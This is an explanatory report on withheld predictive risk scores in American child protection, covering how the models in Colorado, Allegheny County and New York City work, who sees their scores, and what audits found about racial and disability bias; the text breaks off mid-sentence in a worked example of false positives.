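# Explaining a withheld risk score to the people it affects

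## How a risk score reaches a decision about a family

Some public agencies use risk scores to help decide which families to investigate or review. A risk score is a number, computed from records about a person or family, that estimates how likely a defined future event is. American child protection agencies that use a score usually do so at the start of a case, when someone has phoned to report a suspicion but nobody from the agency has met the family. The worker who later visits the family may never see the score, and in many places the parents, their lawyer and the judge don't see it either. A score is withheld if it influences a case while some or all of these people cannot see it.

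States run child protection in the United States, each with its own legal definitions of abuse and neglect, and the federal government supplies part of the money and some of the rules. Fewer children are involved at each stage of the process. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026) gives the federal figures for fiscal year 2024. Agencies received an estimated 4.365 million reports and accepted 47.1 percent of them for a response. They found 532,228 children to be victims, or 15.8 percent of those who received a response. That year, 170,955 children entered foster care, according to the Child Welfare League of America's *The Nation's Children* (2026). Neglect made up about two thirds of confirmed maltreatment, far more than physical or sexual abuse.

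### From the telephone call to the courtroom

In an invented but ordinary case, a teacher calls the county hotline about a seven-year-old who has come to school hungry and in dirty clothes for weeks. State law requires teachers, doctors and police officers to report suspected abuse or neglect. A hotline worker writes down the allegation, and the agency must then either screen the report in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. The test is mostly legal, according to the Children's Bureau's *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020). A worker may screen out a report that contains too little information to follow up or that describes something outside the state's definition of abuse or neglect.

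In many places the call screener who takes a report decides or recommends whether to screen it in, but some agencies use a group. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a risk score in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers, each led by a supervisor, meet every weekday morning to review new reports. A team hears the allegation read aloud, looks up the family's history and talks until everyone agrees. The teams screen in about 30 percent of reports. A family whose report they screen out often never learns that anyone reported it.

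If the team screens in the teacher's report, a caseworker visits within a few hours or days and talks to the mother, and perhaps to the child, the school and the family doctor. If the child seems to be in immediate danger, the agency can move the child to a relative, a shelter or a foster home during the inquiry. At the end, the caseworker decides whether the evidence substantiates the allegation. Most families leave the system around this point, some with an offer of voluntary help.

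If the agency thinks it needs a court's authority to keep the child safe, it files a case in juvenile court, where a judge takes over the decision. The judge can make temporary orders immediately. At a later hearing, the judge weighs the evidence and decides whether maltreatment occurred and whether the court should keep control of the case. The judge may then order the mother to accept services, order the child's removal, or approve a removal the agency has already carried out. According to the Juvenile Law Center's *Introduction to the Child Welfare System*, federal and state law require a court to review any non-emergency removal. After a removal, the agency chooses the placement, and the court should hold a hearing on the child's long-term future within twelve months.

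Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani (2022) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* that the agency makes its most serious decisions at the hotline and during the investigation, when it knows least about a child. The agency learns more once a child is in foster care, but by then nobody can undo the earlier decisions. Screening teams also have only minutes for each report. They do have old records, and a predictive risk model is a way of condensing them.

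### What the model computes

A predictive risk model is a statistical formula that its designers fit to past cases. For the Colorado model they took about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, each concerning one child named in one report, and noted whether the agency had placed that child in foster care within two years. They then fitted a logistic regression, which adds up the recorded facts, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the total into a probability:

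p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ))

Each x is a recorded fact, such as the number of earlier reports about the household, and each b is the weight that best fits the old cases. The designers used a variant called the LASSO, which sets the weights of less useful facts to zero, so the final formula keeps only some of the several hundred facts they started with. The model ranks children moderately well, with an AUC (a standard measure of ranking) of 0.76. This means that, given one child whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the model gives the removed child the higher probability about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

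Most of the model's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. It also uses demographic facts, though not race, ethnicity or disability, and some data from social services. Other places use more data, such as Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which adds records of public welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health, as *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes. The Colorado model does not use the new allegation, because the text of incoming reports never reaches the state servers it runs on. Two children with identical files would get the same score even if one caller described a missed meal and the other a broken arm.

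The model predicts removal, which is an official act. Agencies have records of their own decisions but not of abuse as it actually happened, so designers must choose one of those decisions to stand in for harm. The think tank FREOPP (2026), which favours these models, says that designers choose outcomes frequent enough to measure reliably. Grimon and Mills add that removal is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's records. Substantiated findings seem less reliable, since recorded victims range from 1.2 per 1,000 children in New Jersey to 15.4 in Maine, and Child Welfare Monitor attributes much of that gap to differences in definitions, standards of proof and screening.

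Critics think it is harmful for these models to predict whether a child will be removed from home, because removal depends partly on what reporters, caseworkers and judges do. *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2021 survey by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union, compares the models with criminal justice tools that predict arrest instead of crime. If an agency has watched poor or Black families more closely and removed their children more readily, the model's scores repeat that pattern, and the new investigations add records to the same families' files.

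There is some evidence that the score carries information about harm as well as about the agency's habits. Grimon and Mills compared the Colorado scores with hospital records that the designers did not have. Among children whose screening teams saw no score, those with higher scores went on to have more hospital visits of the kinds that doctors associate with maltreatment, and the pattern held across racial, gender and income groups. But a pattern across thousands of children cannot settle whether one family's score is high because a child is in danger or because the agency has visited so often.

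Workers rarely work with the probability itself. The Colorado software sorts children into twenty bands, or ventiles, from the lowest risk of removal to the highest. These bands are ranks, but they are easy to misread as probabilities. A score of 1 corresponds to less than a 0.5 percent chance of removal within two years, a score of 15 to 14 percent, and a score of 20 to 48 percent. Someone who takes 15 out of 20 to mean a 75 percent risk overestimates it by about five times, and even in the top band slightly more than half of the children stay out of foster care for those two years. The software displays the probability in a corner of the screen, but the teams seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score. When a report names several children, the highest score among them is the most prominent.

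An agency can also set a threshold and flag every case above it for extra review. New York City does this without disclosing the flag to caseworkers or parents. A flag gives less information than a band because a case just over the threshold looks the same as one far above it.

### How many agencies use such models

Most American agencies still rely on manual tools rather than predictive risk models, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the Administration for Children and Families, the federal body that promotes the predictive models. A worker completes a manual tool by answering set questions with set weights.

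Counts of the models in use are incomplete. ACF invited agencies to a roundtable in December 2025, and 21 state and local agencies attended. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reported that only four states among them (California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania) had counties using the models. That figure covers only those who attended, and the same article names New York City as a user. It is also unclear what Oregon's inclusion means, since the state had dropped its own screening tool in 2022.

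The fullest count dates from September 2021, when Samant and colleagues found models in use in at least 11 states, and agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia that had considered them. They defined models fairly broadly, including software that scores neighbourhoods and software that picks out open cases for review. They left out Structured Decision Making, a checklist method then used in 34 states and the District, because it rests mainly on clinical judgement and policy.

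StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reported that only a handful of agencies had adopted predictive analytics, but use may grow soon. In 2026 ACF awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions for three-year pilots, due to begin on 30 September. Some of the pilots will help sort hotline calls.

### What a parent might be told

If the team handling the teacher's report saw a score of 17 before it voted to investigate, the score could have affected the vote. Teams in the Colorado trial wrote the score down in at least 73 percent of the decisions for which they had it. Access to the score changed which families they investigated, while the overall investigation rate stayed the same. In places that flag open cases, a score can also affect how closely supervisors look at an investigation under way.

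The caseworker who then visits the mother has the allegation but no score. Investigators did not have access to the Colorado software. In principle they could have found the score in the team's notes, but Grimon and Mills heard of none who had consulted it. If the mother asks why the agency picked her, the caseworker can only repeat what the teacher said. The team could add little, because the software did not show why a score was high or low. Its members knew what kinds of records went into the model, but an agreement between the designers and the county keeps the final selection of facts confidential.

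The mother might be told four different things, and in the Colorado county different people held them.

| What she might be told | In her case | Who held the information |
|---|---|---|
| That a score was used | The team looked at a risk score before it decided | The screening team |
| What the score was | 17 out of 20, a chance of removal somewhere between 14 and 48 percent | The screening team |
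| What produced it | Earlier reports about her household, and the weight of each | The model's designers |
| Why the decision was right | Weeks of hunger, if the teacher is correct, could amount to neglect under state law | The team and its supervisor |

A lawyer who does not know that a score exists has no reason to ask for it or to build a due process claim on it. Knowing the number helps only someone who also knows the scale. A mother who learns what produced the score can point out errors, such as an earlier report that concerned a different family. To dispute the agency's decision to visit her, she needs its reasons for that decision.

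In practice, parents have mostly been given neither the score nor an explanation of it. In *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* (ABA Journal, winter 2023–24), Samant said the ACLU knew of no agency that gave the score to investigated parents or their lawyers. The same article describes Andrew and Lauren Hackney, whose baby daughter Allegheny County took into custody after she was hospitalized with dehydration. Their lawyer says that when they asked what they could do to get her back, the caseworker replied, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." They learned that a score existed and that it was high, but not what had produced it, and the label was not a reason for keeping their daughter.

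An explanation describes how a score or decision came about, while a justification gives the reasons why the decision is right under the applicable rules. An explanation can be accurate and still fail to justify the decision. Suppose a neighbour complains that the children next door are noisy and their garden is a mess. The family has six old reports on file and scores 19. It may be true that the score is high because of the six reports, but the agency should still screen the call out, because nothing in the complaint is abuse or neglect under state law. The Colorado teams trained on a case much like this one and on its opposite, a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires them to investigate whatever the score.

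Scholars disagree about how explanation relates to justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) follows earlier work in holding that they differ in kind, since an explanation concerns how a decision arose and a justification concerns why it stands. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, go further and argue that people affected by an algorithm gain more from understanding why its decision is correct than from transparency about how it works.

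In hotline screening, an agency can justify a visit from the allegation and the legal definition alone. This gives some support to explaining the decision separately from the score, and it suits agencies that prefer to withhold the score. But agencies cannot visit every family. Suppose two equally serious reports arrive on the same morning, and the team sends a caseworker to only one of the families because its score is higher. The legal reason applies equally to both families, so the mother who was visited needs an explanation that includes the score to understand why the caseworker came to her home and not the other one.

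## Allegheny County: a score only the call screeners see

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million residents, was the first place to give child protection workers a risk score from a predictive model. Its Department of Human Services (DHS) introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016, and staff still use it, according to the department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The county has published several evaluations of the tool and a full list of the facts that one version used, but it does not tell parents the scores their own families received.

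### From county records to a number or a label

Pennsylvania law sorts reports into two kinds. Child protective services (CPS) reports allege abuse as state law defines it, and the county must investigate every one. General protective services (GPS) reports mostly allege neglect, and the county chooses which to investigate. In 2017 the county received 15,768 reports, of which 11,751 were GPS, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The software scores both kinds, but the score matters only for GPS reports.

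The teacher's call about a hungry seven-year-old would be a GPS report. The call screener records the allegation and looks the family up in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from child protection, the county jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health services and other public bodies. She rates the risk and safety of the case herself, then clicks a button to produce the score. The boxes for her own rating lock once she has seen the score, so she cannot change her rating to match it. She then makes a recommendation to her supervisor, who decides.

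For each child in the household, including children the caller never mentioned, the software estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. As in Colorado, the scores are ranks, and each one originally covered about 5 percent of the children in the designers' test data. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

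Sometimes the screener sees no number. An April 2024 research summary from Allegheny County DHS gives the current rules. If the highest score is between 18 and 20 and at least one child is under 16, the screen shows "High-Risk Protocol" and the software sets the decision to screen in, which a supervisor can override. If the highest score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the screen shows "Low-Risk Protocol" and the default is to screen out. The screener gets a number only for the remaining reports. She would see the number if the seven-year-old's household scored 17, but only the "High-Risk Protocol" label if it scored 18 or 20. Screeners, the only people who see the result, therefore get the least detail about the families most likely to face an investigation.

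Some families have no score because the county has only basic facts about them, such as age and address. About 10 percent of incoming reports in April 2017 had no score for this reason.

### Three versions

The meaning of the score has changed over time. Version 1, which ran from August 2016 to November 2018, predicted how likely each child was to be removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and how likely the child was to be reported again within two years if it did not. The screener saw the highest figure from either prediction. A 19 could therefore mean that a child was likely to enter foster care, or only that the child was likely to be reported again.

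In version 2, the county dropped the second prediction, re-report. Screeners had found that reports with high re-report scores often did not look like cases to investigate, and hospital data showed that these scores were less closely related to serious abuse and neglect. Black children are also most over-represented at the stage of new reports. Version 2 used the LASSO, like the Colorado model, and its AUC was 0.76, up from 0.70 for version 1. The designers added birth records and removed public benefits data, because the county's current data no longer matched the older data they had used to build the model. They also removed most behavioural health records.

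Version 2 also used the new allegation, which the Colorado model does not use. The county had left it out at first, reasoning that screeners could judge the allegation themselves while the model assessed longer-term risk. The county added it at the screeners' request because it increased their confidence in the score.

The history after that is less clear. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, date version 3 to July 2019 and describe it as the most recent. But the ACLU's 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, describes an updated form of version 2 that the county was still using in 2021, and treats version 3 as its successor. The two sources may be using the version numbers differently. According to the audit, version 3 once again uses diagnoses of behavioural and mental health disorders. An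 explanation of a family's score would have to begin by identifying which model produced it and when.

### Who may see it

In 2019 the county said that only the call screener and the screening supervisor have access to the score, not investigators or the courts. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) had reported that the main reason was to avoid biasing the investigators who visit the home. The county also hoped that controlling access would reduce stigma. It keeps past scores for quality checks and evaluation, so it could in principle show them to a parent.

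The county was unsure whether the policy should last. In 2019 it said that it was still failing to accept far too many high-risk families for services, or accepting them but not prioritising them properly. It planned to consider showing the score to the manager who assigns investigations and to investigators' supervisors, and using the score in place of a risk assessment that the state requires. Hello Baby, a separate county programme for families with newborns, has its own model.

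The county does not seem to have gone ahead with these plans, and the 2019 policy appears to still hold. The county's 2024 summary states that investigators and caseworkers never see the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues, in an article that appeared in July 2026, write that nobody sees it outside the screening process, and that screeners work in one central office and investigators in regional ones, so they have little chance to talk. Two of the three authors helped design the tool and are well placed to know the policy, although the decisions they analysed date from 2019 and earlier. Neither source mentions judges, but a rule that confines the score to screening would exclude them too.

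The people the county consulted mostly accepted this arrangement. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned, includes an interview with a family court judge who supported the tool. She said she could not examine the algorithm herself but trusted the people who had presented it at a community meeting. Judges like her would decide cases without knowing whether a high score had helped start them.

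The county counts six meetings about the project as community engagement. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, a paper from October 2026, criticises the county's choice of whom to consult. It points out that the stakeholders named in the evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the judge, and argues that these groups stood in for the community. The criticism has some force, although the county opened three of the meetings to more than 30 groups, including the ACLU, and invited consumer groups to its presentations. None of the meetings would have told a particular parent that the county had scored her family.

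### What the screeners did with it

In 2019 Allegheny County DHS published results for reports that screeners handled with version 1 between December 2016 and November 2018. At that time the software marked a report as a "mandatory" screen-in if the removal score was 18 or higher.

| Score category | Reports investigated | Of those investigated, families accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 23% | 29% |
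| Low | 31% | 35% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| "Mandatory" | 61% | 45% |
| All reports | 41% | 39% |

Supervisors closed nearly four in ten of the "mandatory" reports without an investigation. The county explained that many of these reports concerned older children with long histories, where the new allegation did not seem to staff like abuse or neglect. Staff were treating the allegation as the reason to investigate, much as the Colorado teams learned to do with the noisy neighbours. The county was less happy with this, and wrote that it wanted staff to move away from an "allegation-only focus". It also considered pushing staff harder to agree with the model at both ends of the scale.

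Investigators decided whether to accept a family for services without seeing the score, so the acceptance rates in the last column are a rough check on the model. They rise with the score, but only from 35 to 45 percent. This probably understates how well the model distinguishes between families. Screeners sent fewer than a third of the low-scoring reports for investigation and presumably picked the most worrying ones, so the families who weren't investigated probably needed help less often.

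In late 2017 the score had even less influence than these figures suggest. The office was short of staff and calls were increasing, so screeners began sorting reports by how serious the allegation sounded before running the tool. Some reports they put aside as not serious turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. Nobody was monitoring that step, so managers found out partly by luck. The county then introduced weekly tracking.

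Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed the screeners two months after the launch, when 16 replied, and again in early 2017, when 18 did. These numbers are small, but they cover most of the unit. In the second survey, 13 of the 18 said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and two more said this happened more often. Half were confident that the tool could assess risk. The screeners' main complaint was that it could not take account of a family's present circumstances, such as a parent doing well in treatment. One wrote that "the score frequently has nothing to do with what is actually going on". Three of those who did not use the score said they had made up their minds before running the tool.

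The screeners were divided about the display, which showed the score on a coloured thermometer. In the first survey, seven of the 16 found it helpful or somewhat helpful, three found it of little or no help, and six had no opinion. The evaluation's executive summary reverses this, with 70 percent of those who had an opinion finding it of little or no help, but that looks like a mistake, since the detailed figures show that 70 percent found it helpful or somewhat helpful. Some screeners wanted a larger number or better colours, and one thought a plain number would be enough.

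Ninety-four percent of the screeners said they understood what the score predicted. But in later interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, described in the county's 2024 summary, screeners did not know which facts the tool used or how much each one counted. Some reran it with slightly different information to see what would change. Even if a supervisor had allowed one of these screeners to explain a score to a mother, the screener could only have guessed at the reasons for it.

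The screeners seem to have noticed when something was wrong. A technical fault in the tool's first year caused it to display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that screeners' decisions during that period followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. The screeners also had the family's records and the caller's account, and apparently gave these more weight than the displayed score.

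### Investigators as a blind test

Keeping the score from investigators also let the county find out whether it worked. The county hired a Stanford University team led by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert, and Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports the team's findings. The team compared about 31,000 children reported in the 19 months before the launch with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the tool's first four months because at first the software could score a report only if one of the children already had a county record, so it missed newborns whose parents had long histories. They looked for changes in the monthly trends and adjusted for differences in children's age, race and household.

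To judge whether screeners were choosing the right families, the team relied on investigators, who had not seen the score. They counted an investigation as well chosen if the investigator opened a case for services or, when no case was opened, if somebody reported the child again within two months. If investigators had known the score, a high number could have persuaded them to open a case, and that influence would have made the tool seem accurate.

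The overall rate of investigation did not rise substantially, but a larger share of the investigated children met the team's test. The gap in case openings between Black and white children narrowed, mainly because the county opened more cases for white children. Children whose reports were screened out were no less likely than before to be reported again. Among 11 screeners who had worked both with and without the tool, the team found no sign of greater consistency, but with so few screeners it could have detected only a very large change.

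Investigators did not see the score, but at least before the launch they could read much of the history that screeners had collected from the county's databases. This weakens the blind test, because a long record would raise the score and could also make an investigator more inclined to open a case, whether or not the child was in danger. When the county launched the tool, it also stopped requiring a home visit for every report about a four-, five- or six-year-old, and it asked screeners, who until then had only gathered information, to make recommendations. The results therefore reflect both the tool and these changes.

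A second Stanford evaluation covered reports from October 2019 to March 2021. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, children with high scores were much more likely to be investigated than before the tool, and children with low scores were less likely. The share of investigated children with an opened case fell by 20 percent, whereas the first evaluation had found an increase. It fell by almost as much (18 percent) for CPS reports, which the score does not affect, so the county attributes the fall mainly to other policy changes. The evaluation found smaller racial gaps in investigations, case openings and removals, but only the result for case openings was statistically significant. The period also included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

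Rittenhouse and colleagues used CPS reports as a comparison group in their study of removals. Before the county adopted the tool, reports involving Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to be investigated than reports involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by about 3 points, and it cut the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Most of the change came from high-scoring reports, where the software sets the default. This is the best evidence that the tool has made the county's decisions less unequal, though two of the researchers have an interest in the result. Because investigators do not see the score, the study can attribute the change in removals to a change in which families were investigated, and not to the score's influence on caseworkers.

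### One score for the whole household

In 2021 the ACLU obtained the county's data and the model's weights and analysed them with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit organisation of statisticians. One of their main subjects was the decision to show a single score for all the children in a report.

They give an invented example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the five-year-old. The software could show the screener all three scores, only the five-year-old's 5, or only the 18. Under the county's rules it shows "High-Risk Protocol" instead, and the default becomes an investigation. The screener cannot tell that the label comes from the teenager's score. A mother who later learned that her family had been labeled high-risk would naturally think the label was about her youngest child.

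The county has a reasonable case for using the highest score. Its staff had to assess every child on a report long before the tool existed, and showing only the five-year-old's score could hide a serious danger to the fifteen-year-old. But taking the highest score makes high results much more common. Scores of 18 to 20 covered about 15 percent of children in the test data. If three children's scores were independent, the chance of at least one falling in that range would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 percent. Brothers and sisters share most of their records, so the true figure is lower, but a larger family still has more chances of getting the label.

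The audit applied the county's rules to reports from 2010 to 2014. The label would have gone to 33 percent of households with at least one Black member and to 20 percent of other households. Family size did not explain the difference, because Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children. When the auditors gave each child a separate score, the two groups had similar shares at almost every score level.

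These figures come from a simulation on old reports, so they don't show how many families received the label in practice. The county's own early figures also show higher scores for Black children. By the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children had scored between 15 and 20, compared with 39 percent of white children. This is compatible with the findings of Rittenhouse and colleagues, because Black families can receive the label more often even when the county's decisions are less unequal than the ones its screeners made without it.

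The auditors also retrained the model without juvenile probation data. The AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, and more than 10 percent fewer of the families with such a record would have received the high-risk label. In the county's data, 27 percent of reports involving Black households included someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9 percent of other reports. Because these records add almost no accuracy, the county's use of them is a policy choice.

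Some facts count against a family permanently. Pennsylvania deletes an unfounded report of maltreatment after a year and 120 days, after which the tool can no longer use it. But the model also takes into account whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, for any reason. The auditors argue that such facts leave families with no real recourse. A parent whose score was high because of a jail stay 15 years ago could know the score and its cause and still be unable to change the result, because the record would be correct.

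The ACLU asked the county for comments in January and February 2023. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, who carried out the audit, wrote in a shorter account that they never received a response. In its 2024 summary, the county described discussion groups in which parents, lawyers and social workers were mostly negative about such tools. It concluded that their concerns "did not appear justified", partly because the evaluations had found smaller racial gaps. The summary does not cite the audit or discuss the choice to show only the highest score. Officials have also defended the tool as a help to overworked staff. Erin Dalton, then the department's director, told the Associated Press that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

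### The Hackneys and the Justice Department

Andrew and Lauren Hackney's lawyer says a caseworker told them "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. According to Associated Press reports from early 2023, Lauren has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which affects her memory, and Andrew has had difficulty with comprehension since a stroke. They had taken their daughter to hospital themselves because she was refusing her bottles. More than a year after the county took custody of her, she was still in foster care, and the couple wondered whether the tool had singled them out because of their disabilities.

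Under the county's policy, caseworkers don't see scores, so the caseworker's remark is hard to explain. Somebody in the screening office may have passed the score on, the caseworker may have guessed, or the lawyer's account may be inexact. It is also unclear whether the score affected the case. If the report about the baby alleged abuse or severe neglect, state law required an investigation whatever the score. If it was a GPS report, the score could have influenced the decision to investigate, but under the policy it should have played no part in the decision to remove her.

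The model can respond to disability indirectly. The version that the ACLU and HRDAG examined used data on whether the child or the alleged perpetrator had ever used the county's behavioural health services, and on how recently a parent had done so. The auditors compared people in the county's data whose records differed only in the alleged perpetrator's behavioural health history, and those with such a history scored up to three points higher. Adding three points to a score of 15 can result in a high-risk label. The data come from public services, so a parent who pays for private treatment would probably not appear in them.

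Several people filed civil rights complaints about the tool with the Justice Department in the autumn of 2022, according to the Associated Press. The department's lawyers began examining whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities and planned to interview the Hackneys. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* also describes the department's concern that the tool was "forever flagging" disabled parents. HRDAG's account is unreliable on some details. It lists race among the tool's inputs, which the county and Rittenhouse and colleagues both contradict. It also says the ACLU became involved because of the department's concern, although the ACLU already had the county's data in 2021.

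The outcome of the inquiry is unknown. HRDAG's account, updated in November 2024 or later, mentions no finding, and the county's current page on the tool does not refer to the complaints.

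## New York City: a flag not disclosed to caseworkers or parents

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) scores families after it has opened an investigation, and nobody working on the case sees the score. Allegheny County, by contrast, uses its score before an investigation begins, and the call screener sees a number or a label. ACS uses the scores to choose which investigations a team of senior specialists will check. The check can lead to more interviews and phone calls about a family, but ACS does not tell the parents, their lawyer or the caseworker that it used a model to choose the case.

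ACS has used the model since May 2018. The agency conducts about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of them, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's latest inventory of such software. That is about 6 percent, or 200 to 300 cases a month.

### What the model predicts

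The model estimates the chance that ACS will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse of a child within the next two years, an outcome ACS calls "severe harm". This definition excludes neglect, although three quarters of the agency's cases in 2023 alleged only neglect, according to the news site Defector. A mother under investigation because her child came to school hungry can therefore receive extra scrutiny based on a prediction about abuse.

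ACS began work on the model before the killing of Zymere Perkins, a boy whose family it had investigated several times, though accounts often present the model as a response to the deaths of children ACS already knew. The timeline in a presentation by Weiner and Chor (2019), *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services*, shows an ACS group choosing outcomes to predict in 2015 and 2016. *Calculating the Souls of Black Folk* (Abdurahman, 2021) quotes Gladys Carrión, who headed ACS in 2016, on the idea of using predictive analytics: "It scares the hell out of me." Carrión resigned some months later, after Perkins was killed, and the model came into use under Carrión's successor.

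The designers fitted the first version to records of about 200,000 children in investigations that ended in 2013 or 2014. Only 5.7 percent of these children met the definition of severe harm, and the designers needed the others for comparison. Some critics, including the digital rights group EFF, have wrongly described the model as built only from cases in which a child was seriously harmed.

The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* reported that the version journalists have been able to examine used 279 variables. Some describe the family's history with ACS, such as earlier injuries to a child, the number of calls about the child and their length in minutes. Others include the mother's age, the number and ages of the siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the neighbourhood. Defector also lists the state of the home, how the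 family manages money, and whether a parent was abused as a child.

The model was originally a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Unlike Colorado's formula, it had no single weight for each fact, so even staff with full access could not explain a family's score by reading off the weights.

ACS retrained the model in 2025, partly because changes in policy and practice had made the old cases a poor guide to new ones. It used about 815,000 records from investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022 and extended the predictions to families on a separate track called CARES. In the inventory, ACS describes the inputs only as its own records of past and current child welfare involvement, including time in foster care. The earlier list of 279 variables may therefore be out of date, and the inventory does not include a new one.

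### From a flag to a phone call

Suppose the hungry seven-year-old lives in Brooklyn. The teacher calls the state hotline, ACS opens an investigation, and a caseworker visits the mother. Around the tenth day, the software scores every child in the case, and the highest score applies to all of them, as in Allegheny County. If that score is among the highest for open cases, the case goes to the quality assurance unit.

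A reviewer there checks the file for missing documents and steps that ACS requires, such as a conversation between the caseworker and the child's doctor. The reviewer raises any gap with the field office and follows up until it is fixed. A senior specialist may also hold an "action meeting" with the investigators and direct them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. Marisa Kaufman, an ACS spokesperson, told The Markup that these can include interviews with relatives and with "collateral contacts", meaning people outside the household who know the family. They can also include referrals to services and consultations with clinical experts or Family Court Legal Services, the agency's own lawyers.

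The mother notices only that the caseworker has come back with new questions and that someone from ACS has phoned her sister. If she asks why, the caseworker can truthfully say that a senior colleague wanted more information. The caseworker knows about the meeting, and might guess that the model chose the case if they understand how the quality assurance unit gets its cases, but ACS does not say so. The specialist could add little, because ACS also withholds the scores from the unit. The unit's staff can infer that a case ranked high, but not how high, which child's score put it there, or what produced the score.

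Because the unit has a fixed capacity, a family's place on the list also depends on which other families are under investigation at the time. A score that leads to a review in a quiet month could fail to do so in a month with many higher-scoring cases. A full explanation to the mother would have to mention this, although her own file would not show it.

ACS has not studied whether the reviews change what happens to families, including whether children are removed. Kaufman said that it was not feasible to design an experiment to test this. That seems too pessimistic, since researchers in Colorado ran a randomised trial of a risk score. Even without a trial, ACS could compare cases just above the cutoff for review with cases just below it, because it ranks its cases and reviews only the top of the list. Without such a study, it is unclear whether the reviews protect children, lead to unnecessary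 removals, do both or do neither.

The Markup interviewed Karlena Hamblin, a 29-year-old mother in the Brownsville area of Brooklyn. ACS began watching the family when Hamblin was three months pregnant with a daughter. Hamblin grew up in foster care and lost an older child to foster care in 2017, after developing symptoms of postpartum depression and checking into a psychiatric ward. ACS's meeting summaries list past diagnoses but also record that Hamblin "advocates well for herself and her children". ACS could explain its supervision from this history without any model. The history also contains the kinds of facts the model uses, so Hamblin cannot tell whether a flag led to extra visits or questions, and she will probably never find out.

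### What the agency's own audit found

ACS's analysts compared the model with criteria the agency had used earlier to choose cases, such as whether the child was under one year old or a caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol. Their technical audit, which The Markup obtained, found that the model was better at identifying the past cases that ended in harm, though such simple rules are not hard to outperform.

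ACS made a stronger claim to the New York State Comptroller's office, which published an audit of the city's use of AI in February 2023. According to Vice, officials told the office that they had compared the model with experienced caseworkers and that it was better at identifying risk, produced fewer false positives, and was more equitable across racial groups. But ACS could not give the auditors logs of its bias testing or say how often it tested. The auditors still accepted that ACS took steps against bias (City & State, 2023), and ACS said it was addressing their concerns.

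ACS's analysts reported "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which they attributed partly to real differences and partly to "some implicit and systemic biases" in the data. The 2019 list of variables included the child's race. The audited version left race out but kept the family's borough, community district and zoning area, and the analysts acknowledged that such variables could act as partial proxies for race. In New York City, people report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, so the number of past calls probably correlates with race too.

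Kaufman said that ACS checks whether the model performs similarly for all racial groups and makes similar predictions for children with similar histories. A model could pass both checks and still flag Black families far more often, because their histories with ACS differ from those of other families. Weiner and Chor list equal impact on all groups and equal error rates as separate fairness goals. When one group has more substantiated allegations than another, an imperfect model generally can't achieve one goal without falling short on the other.

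### Why most flags are wrong

The analysts also wrote that, because severe harm is so rare, the model's predictions about hundreds of cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". This is normal for a model that predicts a rare event.

Imagine 1,000 children under investigation, 60 of whom will be the subject of a substantiated abuse allegation within two years. This is close to the 5.7 percent in ACS's data. Weiner and Chor describe a threshold that catches half of such children and wrongly flags 12 percent of the rest. Applied to the 1,000 children, it gives these results:

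| | Abuse substantiated within two years | No abuse substantiated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 113 | 143 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 827 | 857 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 143 flagged children, or 21 percent, go on to have the outcome. The general formula is:

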